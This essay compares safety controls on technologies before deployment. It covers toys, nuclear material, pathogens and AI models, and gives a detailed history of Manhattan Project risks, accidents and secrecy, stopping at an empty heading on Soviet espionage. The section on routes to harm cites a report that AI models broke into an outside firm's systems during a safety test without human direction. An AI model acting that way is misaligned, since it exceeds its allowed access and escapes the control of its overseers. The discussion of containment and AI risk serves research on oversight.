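# Security risks during the development of dangerous technologies, and the Manhattan Project as a model of containment

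## How a technology can do harm before it is deployed

Safety rules for most manufactured goods take effect shortly before the product reaches a customer, but some technologies can hurt people long before then. A weapons test can scatter radioactive dust over farmland, an infected technician can carry a virus out of a laboratory, and a spy can copy the plans for an unfinished bomb. A technology is deployed when it serves its purpose or goes to outside users; for a weapon, that is when it is used or delivered to the armed forces. Everything earlier counts as development. Regulators have settled on two quite different moments to step in, and it is not obvious which is right for a new technology.

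American safety rules for toys apply after the design stage. According to the *Third Party Testing Guidance* from the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), an outside laboratory must test nearly every children's product before the manufacturer or importer can certify it. The firm must test again if it changes the product significantly, and at intervals during production. The certificate must accompany the shipment, and retailers must get a copy, according to the CPSC's general guidance. A prototype bear with a loose glass eye is no danger to children while it stays in the workshop, so checking toys before they ship is early enough.

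The law restricts even the possession of nuclear material. Under the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *License requirements*, nobody subject to the rules may own, acquire, use or transfer "special nuclear material", chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium, without a licence. A researcher who never intends to sell anything still needs one. The commission also has requirements on criticality accidents, which are unintended nuclear chain reactions that give off intense radiation without a bomb-like explosion. Physical-protection rules in the eCFR, the online edition of the federal regulations, require licensees to guard the material against sabotage, theft and diversion. A large exception, reprinted on the federal regulations website CustomsMobile, covers the Energy Department's main contractors when they research, manufacture, store or test atomic weapons, work that the department supervises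 itself.

Pathogens are regulated in a similar way. The eCFR's *Registration and related security risk assessments* forbids anyone without a certificate or an exemption to possess or use a "select agent", meaning a pathogen or toxin on an official list. The certificate covers specific activities at one location for up to three years. The Attorney General's office first assesses whether the person in charge is a security risk, and the government can withhold the certificate until it has inspected the site or read its security and biosafety plans. The Federal Select Agent Program, which runs the scheme, carried out 196 inspections in 2024 and can inspect without notice.

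Some genetic experiments need approval before they begin, both from the director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and from the institution's own biosafety committee. According to the University of Oregon's *Guide to the NIH Guidelines* (2026), the guidelines bind every institution that takes NIH money for this kind of research. The requirement does not cover companies that take no such money.

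The two approaches differ because a bad toy can hurt people only once a customer has it, whereas a flask of anthrax bacteria needs only a careless or malicious holder. So a reasonable test for a new technology is whether it can injure strangers while its makers still hold it. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, argues that powerful AI can, because theft, misuse by staff and unintended behaviour can all put the public at risk before a release. The AI companies' own policies fall between the toy rules and the nuclear ones. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists among their shared features a timetable for tests during training as well as before and after deployment. These are promises by the companies, however, rather than conditions of a state licence.

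Early control burdens researchers by requiring permits for work that may turn out to be harmless. Nuclear and pathogen laws limit this burden by listing the dangerous materials in advance. Such a list is much harder to write for a technology whose dangers nobody has identified yet.

### The Manhattan Project and the AI model

The Manhattan Project was the American programme, with British and Canadian partners, that built the first atomic bombs. The US Army set it up in August 1942 for fear that Germany would build a bomb first. General Leslie Groves directed it from that September, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the weapons. The project exploded a test device in July 1945, three weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, and ended at the close of 1946. In *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, the historian Wellerstein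 (2013) takes a peak workforce of 125,310 from the project's personnel records. Because turnover was high, he estimates that about half a million people worked on the bomb during the war. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, the philosopher Ord (2022) puts the cost up to August 1945 at 1.83 billion dollars, or about 30 billion in 2016 money. The Department of Energy's *Manhattan Project Background Information and Preservation Work* gives higher official figures of 130,000 workers and 2.2 billion dollars by the end of the war, although the monthly accounts reach that sum only at the end of 1946.

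An AI model of the kind that answers questions or writes software is a file of numbers. The numbers start out random, and the model produces gibberish. During training, a program gives the model a passage of text with the next word hidden, compares the model's guess with the real word, and adjusts the numbers slightly to improve the next guess. Thousands of specialised chips repeat this for weeks or months over a vast amount of text. Developers then run further rounds of training in which the model scores higher for useful answers or completed tasks, and the program adjusts the numbers to raise the model's scores.

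Training a model produces a set of numbers called weights. Anyone who copies them has the model and, with suitable computers, can run it without repeating the training or getting permission from the company that paid for it. Developers have to test the model to find out what it can do, because they did not program its abilities line by line. They can also make it an AI agent by connecting it to software tools and letting it work towards a goal over many steps.

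### Stages of development and routes to harm

Work on a bomb, a pathogen or an AI model goes through roughly similar stages, although the three are very different things. The stages often overlap, and their order can vary.

| Stage | Atomic bomb | Dangerous pathogen | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | First self-sustaining chain reaction, in Chicago | Planning experiments on the organism | Small trial models, new training methods |
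| Building | Enriching uranium, making plutonium | Growing or altering the organism | Training the full model |
| Testing | Explosion in New Mexico, July 1945 | Infecting cells or animals | Trials of what the model can do |
| Storage | Bombs and spare cores under guard | Vials in a freezer | Weights on the company's servers |
| Internal use | Almost none | Further laboratory work | Staff use the model for their own work |
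| Deployment | Hiroshima, August 1945 | Use as a weapon | Release to customers |

A technology can be dangerous from the earliest stage of research. Enrico Fermi's team produced a nuclear chain reaction at the University of Chicago, and Argonne National Laboratory, which grew out of that work, records that the experiments moved to a site outside the city because they were dangerous. Testing can be as hazardous as use, since a bomb test releases the weapon's full force. A vial or a file can be stolen from storage even when nobody is using it. A company can also use an AI model internally for months before any customer sees it. This stage hardly exists for a bomb, since its only use is deployment.

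A technology can do harm in four ways before it is deployed. One is an accident during development that injures workers or people living nearby. By the end of the war, Los Alamos had taken half of its plutonium chemists and metallurgists off that work because tests found too much plutonium in their urine.

A hazard can also escape from the place where people are studying it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that in July 2026, models belonging to the AI company OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models and data for other developers, during a safety test and without a human directing them. An escape differs from an accident because the hazard keeps going. A criticality accident ends when the chain reaction stops, but an escaped virus infects one person after another, and an AI agent on an outside network can keep acting until somebody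 cuts it off.

The third route is theft or leakage, in which outsiders get the design, the material or the model weights. The Soviet Union got bomb secrets this way from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos.

The fourth is misuse by an insider, a person with authorised access who turns the technology to their own ends. METR gives the example of an employee at an AI company who misuses a model for ideological or practical reasons. Fuchs was also an insider, but theft differs from misuse because it puts the technology in someone else's hands. A search at the gate or a limit on outgoing data may catch a theft, but misuse can happen without the technology ever leaving the building. Because the insider has a legitimate reason to work with the technology, the only people likely to notice misuse are colleagues or whoever reviews the records of what that person did.

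The rules for pathogens already address most of the ways a technology can do harm before it is deployed. Inspectors from the Federal Select Agent Program check that laboratories can prevent unauthorised access, theft, loss and release, none of which is covered by the kind of certificate issued for a toy.

### Three meanings of containment

People say that a programme "contained" a technology and may mean any of three things.

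Physical containment keeps a hazard inside the place where people study it. It can rely on distance, as at Argonne, or on sealed rooms and filtered air. The equivalent for an AI agent is a sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to keep a program from reaching anything outside it.

Secrecy keeps knowledge, designs or files from outsiders who could use them. It can fail even when a site's physical barriers are intact, because someone can walk out the front gate with a document or with what they remember.

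Material control limits a technology by limiting access to a scarce physical input. For the bomb, that input was fissile material, uranium or plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Only 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is the isotope a uranium bomb needs, and Ord attributes about 60 per cent of the Manhattan Project's budget to separating it from the rest. All the scientific work, theoretical and practical, accounted for 8 per cent of the budget. A country that learned how a bomb works would therefore still have had most of the expense ahead of it, so a government might hope to stop others by controlling material even after the knowledge is out. Its success would depend a good deal on which material it controlled. The United States and Britain tried to corner uranium ore and held about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade supply by the end of the war, but Ord points out that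 low-grade ore is too plentiful for the monopoly to last.

A measure that improves one kind of containment can weaken another. Groves compartmentalized the Manhattan Project, telling each worker only what the job required. Compartmentalization helps secrecy, but a plant worker who does not know that a tank holds enriched uranium has no reason to keep it apart from the next tank, and too much of the material in one place can cause a criticality accident.

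### What nobody can take back

When a toy turns out to be unsafe, the manufacturer can stop selling it and recall those already sold. Some owners never hear of the recall, but fewer dangerous toys remain in circulation. No such procedure exists for a stolen design or an escaped pathogen. The thief can copy the design and has no reason to disclose how many copies exist, and the pathogen reproduces on its own.

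Published knowledge is hard to withdraw. In March and April 1939, a team in Paris published results suggesting that a nuclear chain reaction was possible, although the physicist Leo Szilard had urged them to keep the results secret. Ord judges that nobody could have contained the news after that. Secrecy might not have delayed others for long, since three physicists had reached the same idea independently within about a week of one another.

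A company that finds a fault in a released AI model can withdraw it from the public service, which cuts off outsiders who were using it that way, and can stop its own staff from using it. METR points out that training is harder to undo, because once the weights exist somebody can steal them, even if the company never trains or runs the model again. Deleting the weights would end that risk, provided nobody has already copied them.

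When a loss is permanent, it still matters a great deal how quickly it is discovered. A laboratory that learns within a day that a technician is infected can isolate the technician and trace contacts, but after a month it may be too late to contain the infection. A government that knows a design has leaked can at least stop planning as if no one else had it. Each case that follows, from the wartime bomb laboratories to the AI companies of 2026, therefore covers what the programme meant to contain and how, what got out anyway, and who found out and when.

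## The Manhattan Project: dangers in the tests and laboratories

The Manhattan Project's physicists considered the worst possible testing accident before they had a laboratory to build a bomb in. In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a small group in Berkeley, California, to work out how an atomic bomb would behave. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) names eight people who joined him, including Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Hans Bethe, an authority on how stars produce energy.

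The group was already thinking about a more powerful weapon, the hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei. Light nuclei can also release energy by fusing, if enormous heat drives them together. Fermi had suggested in 1941 that a fission explosion could start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and Teller spent the next decade trying to build a bomb based on that idea.

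Teller asked what the same heat would do to ordinary air. Nearly four-fifths of the atmosphere is nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei can fuse. If each fusion heated the surrounding air enough to cause more, the reaction might spread across the Earth. The hydrogen in sea water raised a similar fear. Had such a reaction been possible, a single test in a desert would have been enough to start it, and Ord adds that a secret German test would have been as dangerous as an American one. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, later wrote that the physicist Werner Heisenberg never gave him a final answer on whether a fission reaction could be kept under control with certainty.

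### What the physicists concluded before Trinity

Oppenheimer took the question to Arthur Compton, who ran the project's laboratory in Chicago. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), they discussed it at Compton's holiday home on a lake in Michigan. Compton recalled that they agreed further experiments were needed, and that he thought it "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to run any chance of ending human life.

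In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe says his calculations showed that the nitrogen reaction was "just incredibly unlikely", and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon accepted this. Teller later gave the problem to Konopinski at Los Alamos, whose more detailed work, in Bethe's account, settled it before the first test, code-named Trinity, on 16 July 1945. That day, Fermi offered to take bets on whether the atmosphere would catch fire. Bethe took this as a joke to relieve the tension, and said he himself worried that a component he had helped design might fail. The flash lasted longer than James Conant, a senior official of the project, had expected, and for a moment he thought the air had ignited.

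It is harder to say how settled the question was in July 1945. Bethe was certain, but he was speaking 46 years later. Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the earlier conclusions relied on longer extrapolations from known facts. Teller was promoting the hydrogen bomb at the time, so he had a motive to make the earlier risk look larger, but he was right about the extrapolation. As Wiescher and Langanke point out, nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists could not rule out ignition by experiment. They went ahead with the test on the basis of a strong theoretical argument.

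### The argument of 1946

The best-known written version of the argument is *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), a secret Los Alamos report by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin. It dates from August 1946, thirteen months after Trinity, so it may not match the wartime reasoning exactly. The underlying idea is that air would keep fusing only if the reaction supplied heat faster than the heat escaped, just as a log keeps burning only if its flames do the same.

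The heat would come from reactions between nitrogen nuclei. In the most productive one, two nuclei turn into magnesium and helium and release 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). The fragments fly off, strike other nuclei and warm the air. But the hot nuclei also pass energy to the electrons around them, and fast electrons give off X-rays when they swerve past a nucleus. Air is transparent to these X-rays, so they carry the energy away. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller called the ratio of energy lost to energy gained the "safety factor", and the reaction dies out as long as this ratio stays above one.

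Nobody had measured the fusion rate, so they chose one high enough to overstate the danger. They assumed that two nitrogen nuclei always fuse on contact and that every fusion releases the full 17.7 MeV. In one version of the calculation, they also ignored the electric repulsion that keeps slow nuclei apart.

Even so, losses exceeded gains at every temperature, though the margin varied widely. *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* (Yiu, 2020) gives a ratio of a thousand to one at 11 billion degrees. At a little over 100 billion degrees, the safety factor fell to about 1.6, which the three physicists found disquieting.

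A margin of 1.6 is thin when the main quantity is a guess, but no bomb could bring the air anywhere near the required temperature. According to Yiu, a bomb briefly reaches tens of millions of degrees, thousands of times below the danger point. The hot region would also have to be large, because fragments escape from a small one before warming anything. Konopinski and his colleagues considered a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius. Heating it to the danger point would take the complete fission of well over a thousand tonnes of bomb material, whereas the Trinity device held about six kilograms of plutonium. A still larger ball would lose additional energy because escaping light would take it from the hot electrons.

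They still concluded that further work was "highly desirable", because the argument was complicated and its experimental basis was poor. Physicists at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, did that work in the early 1950s with an accelerator built for the purpose. Because of compartmentalization, nobody told them directly why the measurements mattered. Wiescher and Langanke report that nitrogen nuclei fused less readily than Teller's group had assumed.

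Bethe (1946) had already given the public a simpler argument that March, as the Navy prepared to explode bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, one of them under water. A bomb heats the surrounding air or water to about a million degrees. The centre of an ordinary star is at about 20 million degrees, and even there the most likely reactions take millions of years to use up their fuel. A star stays hot because radiation can hardly get out of it, but a small pocket of hot water would lose its heat almost at once. Bethe calculated that even at the temperature of a star's centre, fusion in such a pocket would replace at most one part in 10^26 of the lost heat. He concluded that existing bombs were "safe by enormous margins", but he wanted the question examined again before anyone tested an improved design.

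### "Three in a million"

A different account is better known than either of these. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published a conversation with Compton in *The American Weekly* magazine. In the passage that Yiu reprints, Compton tells her he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million. Calculations then put the chance slightly lower, and the work continued.

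Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics, repeated the figure in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1975. Bethe replied that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton and that no such probability had ever existed, because ignition was "simply impossible". He told Horgan that Compton had gone on worrying because he had never seen Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. Horgan's retelling gives the figure as one in three million, a ninth of Buck's.

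Compton may well have told Buck what risk he would have accepted, but it is much harder to believe that physicists calculated a chance just below it. The claim appeared second-hand, fourteen years after the test, and neither LA-602 nor Bethe's 1946 article contains a probability. Both compare energy gained with energy lost, which shows whether a reaction can spread. A probability would also require an estimate of how likely that comparison is to be wrong.

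### A few people deciding for everyone

Ord credits the physicists with taking Teller's worry seriously when other teams might have dismissed it, but he objects to the conditions in which they checked it. Wartime secrecy ruled out external review, so a calculation about the survival of humanity got less scrutiny than an ordinary journal article. The physicists also wanted their country to have the bomb, which made them prone to find the answer they hoped for. Finally, Ord doubts that a single nation, let alone a handful of its scientists, had the right to decide for everyone that the checking was good enough.

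He suggests two things the project could have done without breaking secrecy. It could have appointed a "red team" to make the strongest case against going ahead, including the argument that even a small remaining chance was too much. It could also have asked a second group of physicists to study the problem independently and see whether they found the same reasons for thinking it safe. Critics now ask AI developers for outside review on similar grounds.

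The usual reply is that the margin was so wide that better procedure would have changed nothing, and later work supports this. Dudley's article led the government to ask for a new assessment from Lawrence Livermore, one of the two American laboratories that design nuclear weapons. The laboratory's director reported the result in *LLL Comments on the Ultimate Catastrophe* (Batzel, 1975). His staff assumed a fusion rate five times higher than the one LA-602 had used for nuclei that touch. They then simulated an explosion of 375 megatons (the energy of 375 million tons of TNT), more than seven times the largest ever set off. The burning stopped after adding less than 2.5 per cent to the energy of the explosion. Livermore had an interest in the result, but with such extreme assumptions, bias was unlikely to change it much.

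This answers the question about the atmosphere better than it answers Ord, because a procedure can be too weak even when it reaches the right conclusion, as Bethe and Konopinski did. The same small group also misjudged a closely related problem. Bethe recalled that in 1942 they thought an atomic bomb might very easily ignite liquid deuterium, which turned out to be very difficult. They had overestimated how readily nuclear fuel burns, which is reassuring about the air, but it was still a large mistake by some of the best physicists of the time.

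### Castle Bravo

Ord's main evidence that such mistakes can be dangerous is a later test, Castle Bravo, in which the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini on 1 March 1954. The designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of about 5 megatons, but the actual yield was 15 megatons, roughly a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The fuel contained lithium, which comes in two main forms. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, the nucleus breaks up and produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily with deuterium. The designers expected lithium-7 to contribute nothing and removed much of it. But the fast neutrons in the explosion also broke up lithium-7, producing more tritium. According to Ord, the remaining lithium-7 contributed more energy than the lithium-6. Weapon designers later made lithium-7 the standard main ingredient.

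*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) reports that fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and contaminated a Japanese fishing boat so badly that one of the crew died. *Experiment in Annihilation*, a chronicle of the test, quotes a member of Congress who said the explosion so far exceeded expectations that "you might say it was out of control". President Eisenhower admitted that it had surprised the scientists.

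Ord argues that the Los Alamos scientists had spent longer on the Bravo calculation than their predecessors had spent on whether a bomb would ignite the atmosphere, and knew more about fusion. He wants less than a 1 per cent chance of a major error in a calculation on which human survival depends, and because of the Bravo error he doubts that the wartime group could have promised that.

The two calculations had different aims, which weakens the comparison. The Bravo designers were trying to predict the yield accurately, so any reaction they left out would make the prediction wrong. Konopinski's group was looking for an upper limit and had already assumed that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they touch, so it would have made little difference if nitrogen were more reactive than they expected. Their limit could still have been wrong if they had overestimated the losses, and LA-602 allows for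 a remote chance of some less simple form of burning. Bravo is good evidence that experts can overlook a reaction when a great deal depends on it, but weaker evidence that Konopinski's group could have overlooked one capable of igniting the air.

### What a small probability leaves out

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg turn this kind of doubt into a formula. Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. That figure holds only if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. The overall chance is then

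P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The first part is the risk the report describes. The second is the risk that remains because the report may be wrong.

Compton's supposed figure can serve as an example, with the other numbers invented. Suppose the chance of disaster is 3 in a million if the argument holds, the chance that the argument is wrong is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of disaster if it is wrong is 1 in 100. The first case adds 0.000003 × 0.999, or just under 3 in a million, to the total risk. The second adds 0.01 × 0.001, or 10 in a million. The total is about 13 in a million, more than four times the original estimate, and roughly three-quarters of it comes from the possibility that the argument is wrong.

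The result depends heavily on the last of those numbers, as a second illustrative case makes clear.

| Chance of disaster if the argument is wrong | Risk if the argument is sound | Added risk from a possible mistake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3 in a million | 10 in a million | 13 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 3 in a million | 0.001 in a million | 3 in a million |

Much of the disagreement between Ord and Bethe is about which row describes 1945, which depends on how likely it is that the atmosphere would have been at serious risk if the nitrogen calculation had contained an error. Bethe's factor of 10^26 suggests that an ordinary error would have made no difference. Someone who suspects that the physicists had missed a whole process will choose a higher probability, but has no good way to estimate how much higher.

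The chance that an argument is wrong is easier to estimate, because there are records of past errors. Ord and colleagues cite a study of retracted medical papers, which estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Retractions catch only the more serious and visible flaws. Hospital staff get about 1 or 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, despite knowing that a patient's life may depend on the calculation. A physicist with time to check should do better, but probably not thousands of times better.

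Ord and colleagues also say that an argument can fail in its general theory, in the model that applies the theory to a particular case, or in its arithmetic. They class Bravo as a failure of the model because the designers understood the relevant physics but left out a reaction, an error that rechecking the arithmetic would not have caught.

An estimated risk of one in a billion has hardly any room to fall and a great deal of room to rise. The objection that the true risk might just as easily be lower than the estimate would be fair for a risk of 50 per cent, but not for one this small. Another objection is that no argument is certain, so the method would forbid everything. Ord and colleagues answer that a second, independent argument reduces the chance that all of them are wrong at once. A 2008 safety study of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, used three such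 arguments, with the second needed only if the first failed and the third only if both did. Bethe had done something similar in 1946 when he checked his calculation against the stars, although he warned that this was only supplementary evidence because the temperatures inside stars were also theoretical.

People can put too much trust in a very small probability estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) cites a talk in which one of the collider study's physicists, Michelangelo Mangano, spoke of probabilities below 10^-40, but no human argument is that reliable. An earlier American accelerator had been running for five years before the researchers Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in its safety report. The report relied on the fact that natural high-energy collisions had never destroyed the Earth. But people can live only on a planet that has survived,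 so they would observe the same thing even if most planets had been destroyed. After they corrected for this, the estimated risk was still very low.

### Inventions that destroy at the first trial

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, later named the kind of technology Teller had feared. It calls a technology a "type-0 vulnerability" if it carries a hidden risk that leads, by default, to the accidental devastation of civilisation once the technology is discovered. The first use can cause this without misuse or war, so rules adopted afterwards come too late.

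The first atomic test could not have destroyed the world, because air cannot sustain the reaction, so the case does not show that any technology carries this danger. It does show that scientists may have to judge whether a technology carries it before the first trial, and before they have measured some important quantities. They could do so in 1942 because Teller happened to ask the question and nuclear physics was already advanced enough to answer it. Trinity's safe outcome is little evidence of how well scientists make such judgments, because if they had been wrong, nobody would have been left to study the mistake.

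### The people the project did harm

The deaths at Los Alamos came from a danger its physicists understood well. On the evening of 21 August 1945, after Japan had agreed to surrender, Harry Daghlian was stacking tungsten carbide bricks around a plutonium core meant for a third bomb. The bricks reflected neutrons back into the plutonium, and each one brought it closer to a chain reaction. As he held another brick over the pile, his instruments showed that adding it would be too much. He pulled the brick back, but it slipped from his hand and fell onto the pile, causing a criticality accident. He took the pile apart by hand and died of radiation sickness 25 days later. He had broken the laboratory's rules by working without a colleague, and only a guard was in the room with him.

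Nine months later the same core killed Louis Slotin. On 21 May 1946 he was showing colleagues how to bring the plutonium close to a chain reaction by lowering a beryllium shell over it. He used the blade of a screwdriver to keep the shell from closing. The screwdriver slipped, those in the room saw a blue flash, and Slotin knocked the shell away. He died nine days later. The seven others present survived the immediate effects. Los Alamos then stopped assembling such experiments by hand and had its staff run them by remote control, a precaution it could have taken after Daghlian's death.

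The Trinity test harmed people who did not know the project existed. In June 1945 two Los Alamos scientists, Joseph Hirschfelder and John Magee, warned that radioactive dust could fall from the bomb's cloud. The Army sent out monitoring teams and prepared to evacuate people, but it did not warn residents beforehand or evacuate any afterwards, even though the monitors found high readings near some ranches. It told the newspapers that an ammunition store had blown up. Families went on drinking rainwater collected from their roofs and milk from their own cows. Five days after the test Stafford Warren, the project's chief medical officer, advised Groves that any similar explosion should take place at least 150 miles from where people lived. Fallout had travelled much further. Kodak traced spots on its film to contaminated packaging from a mill in Indiana, about a thousand miles from the test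 site.

In 2020, the National Cancer Institute published an estimate of the cancers caused by the Trinity test. Its researchers worked out likely radiation doses from the surviving measurements of fallout and from interviews about what New Mexicans ate and drank in the 1940s, then applied known rates of cancer per dose. They concluded that the test had probably caused several hundred cancers, mostly of the thyroid, among the roughly half a million people who lived in the state in 1945. The uncertainty is wide because few measurements survive and the interviews took place some seventy years after the test.

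Residents' groups, chiefly the Tularosa Basin Downwinders Consortium, consider the estimate too low. They argue that a few interviews cannot establish how much rainwater and home-grown food rural families consumed, and that estimates for typical residents are a poor guide to a household in the path of the cloud. The projections also count only cancers. In 2019, Kathleen Tucker and Robert Alvarez reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that infant deaths in New Mexico rose in the months after the test. Statewide figures cannot establish the cause, since infections also killed many infants in those years, and nobody collected the evidence that might have established it. Congress created a compensation scheme in 1990 for people living downwind of the later tests in Nevada, and extended it to New Mexico in 2025.

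## What the Manhattan Project kept secret and what it lost

The Army's false report of an exploding ammunition store was a small part of its effort to hide the atomic bomb from enemies, allies and most Americans. Germany and Japan heard little more than rumours. The Soviet Union, then an ally, had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb within about three months of the Trinity test.

### Keeping results out of the journals

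Physicists began keeping secrets about the bomb well before the Army took an interest. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, while living in Britain, and later transferred his patent application to the British Navy to keep it secret. After news of fission spread in January 1939, he expected others to have the same idea and began asking colleagues not to publish. He persuaded Fermi but not the team in Paris.

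Many scientists disliked the idea of withholding research. Ord points out that Fermi and Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led the Paris team, wanted to publish their own hard-won discoveries. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr objected because he believed science had to be completely open to rise above national disputes. According to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, a US government history, American scientists accepted secrecy only after war had broken out in Europe. In April 1940 the National Research Council set up a committee that persuaded most of them to withhold papers on uranium fission. Szilard stopped an article by a physicist named Turner on a plutonium bomb, and another by Fermi on using graphite in nuclear reactors.

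Fermi's silence may have hindered German nuclear research. German physicists measured graphite wrongly, gave up on it and had to rely on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from a Norwegian plant that the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. But secrecy was only partly responsible, because Soviet physicists published the correct result on graphite in an American journal in 1940 and nobody in Germany seems to have noticed. An American paper on neptunium, the element that decays into plutonium, also appeared that year. Soviet physicists saw the paper's importance only three years later, after spies had told them about plutonium.

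### Sites, staff and paperwork

Voluntary silence could not protect a programme with tens of thousands of workers. When the Army took over in 1942, it looked for remote sites. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Physical Lab Security* describes the need for a secluded place to build the bomb laboratory. The Army put the reactors that made plutonium at Hanford, in Washington State, rather than with the uranium plants at Oak Ridge. One reason, according to an account published by the Nuclear Museum in Albuquerque, was that traces of radioactivity would have reached Knoxville, near Oak Ridge, and revealed the work.

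Even a remote site needs deliveries, and these can attract attention. In *Los Alamos From Below*, the physicist Richard Feynman recalls that staff at Princeton were told not to buy train tickets to Albuquerque at the small local station, because so many purchases might arouse suspicion. Feynman reasoned that one ticket would do no harm if everyone else obeyed. But the group had been sending crates of instruments to Albuquerque for weeks, and when he bought his ticket there, the man at the station said, "Oh, so all this stuff is for you!"

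Security officers checked the background of everyone they hired, and looked harder at scientists who had recently come from abroad. But the project was short of trained people, so its leaders weighed the risk of employing someone against what that person could contribute. Oppenheimer is the outstanding example. His wife and brother were former Communists, and he had given money to causes the party supported, though he never joined it. In June 1943 Boris Pash, an Army counterintelligence officer, reported that Oppenheimer might still have ties to the party. Pash suggested warning him and assigning him two bodyguards who would also watch him. He expected Oppenheimer's concern for his reputation to keep him loyal. Groves ordered Oppenheimer's clearance in July, "irrespective of the information which you have", because he considered Oppenheimer essential. Groves later conceded that no agency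 responsible only for security would have cleared him.

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". Officials divided up the blueprints for the production plants, and plant managers spread orders for raw materials among several suppliers so that nobody could guess what the materials were for. Workers at one uranium plant got a plausible but false explanation of what it made. According to the Nuclear Museum, nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

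Groves also restricted what the laboratories could share with each other. In June 1943 he, Compton and Oppenheimer agreed on a list of which subjects Chicago and Los Alamos could discuss and who could discuss them. To discuss the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago in person.

Los Alamos was more open internally. According to the Department of Energy's *Scientists and Security*, Groves first planned to make its scientists uniformed military officers, but Oppenheimer stressed that they had to be able to talk freely to one another. Oppenheimer held weekly meetings where senior scientists discussed problems from across the laboratory.

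### Counterintelligence

Major John Lansdale, a lawyer in civilian life, ran the search for spies. He set up a semi-secret group inside Army intelligence. Its contacts around the country reported to him instead of their own commanders, and he reported to Groves. When the War Department decided that regional commands would take over such work from January 1944, Groves moved the whole group into the Manhattan Project. It eventually had eleven branch offices. Its agents posed as hotel clerks, electricians and gamblers, and used telephoto cameras and hidden recorders. Some acted as bodyguards to Oppenheimer, Fermi and other leading scientists.

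The project's security agents spent much of their time on careless talk. The Federation of American Scientists' *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 "Leaks"* (2014) takes its count from the project's official history, which the government had just finished declassifying. Most of the leaks were apparently accidental, but there were also about 100 suspected cases of espionage and 200 of sabotage. Staff responsible for leaks usually got a reprimand and a reminder of the Espionage Act. In 1943 agents investigated several Protestant ministers in the South who had preached about the energy in tiny amounts of uranium-235, and found that the source was a harmless pamphlet from a Bible college in Chicago.

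Investigators never traced any sabotage to an enemy agent. Someone drove nails into underground power cables at Oak Ridge, but the evidence pointed to disgruntled employees.

### The press, the mail and Congress

In June 1943 the Office of Censorship asked American editors and broadcasters not to mention atomic energy or a list of elements that included uranium and plutonium. Groves had hesitated to join this voluntary scheme because he feared it would do more harm than good. The project's own staff checked about 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. They let papers near Oak Ridge and Hanford report news such as the Army's purchase of land, since total silence would have attracted more attention. Late in 1943 several Tennessee papers quoted an official who mentioned secret work in the state on a weapon that might end the war. The censors had the story withdrawn before it spread widely.

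Officers read private letters at Los Alamos. Feynman says they had no legal right to do this inside the United States, so the scientists had to "volunteer" to leave their envelopes open. His wife once sent him a shopping list that included litharge and glycerine, ingredients for a cement. The censor took the list for a code and removed it.

Hiding the project from Congress was harder, because Congress had to pay for it. Groves at first took the money from general Army engineering funds. By early 1944 he needed at least 600 million dollars for the next financial year, too much to go unnoticed. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson briefed three leaders of the House of Representatives, and in June he briefed four senators. They guided the funding through Congress, and more than 500 other members voted for it without knowing its purpose.

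Albert Engel, a Michigan congressman on the committee that approved spending, demanded to see the sites in February 1945 after hearing rumours of waste. Stimson promised him a visit, which persuaded him not to object in public, and Engel and four colleagues toured Oak Ridge in May. Harry Truman learned the details of the project only after he became president in April. The Federation of American Scientists sees these arrangements, including the concealed budget, as the template for secret American programmes in the Cold War.

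### What reached the Soviet Union

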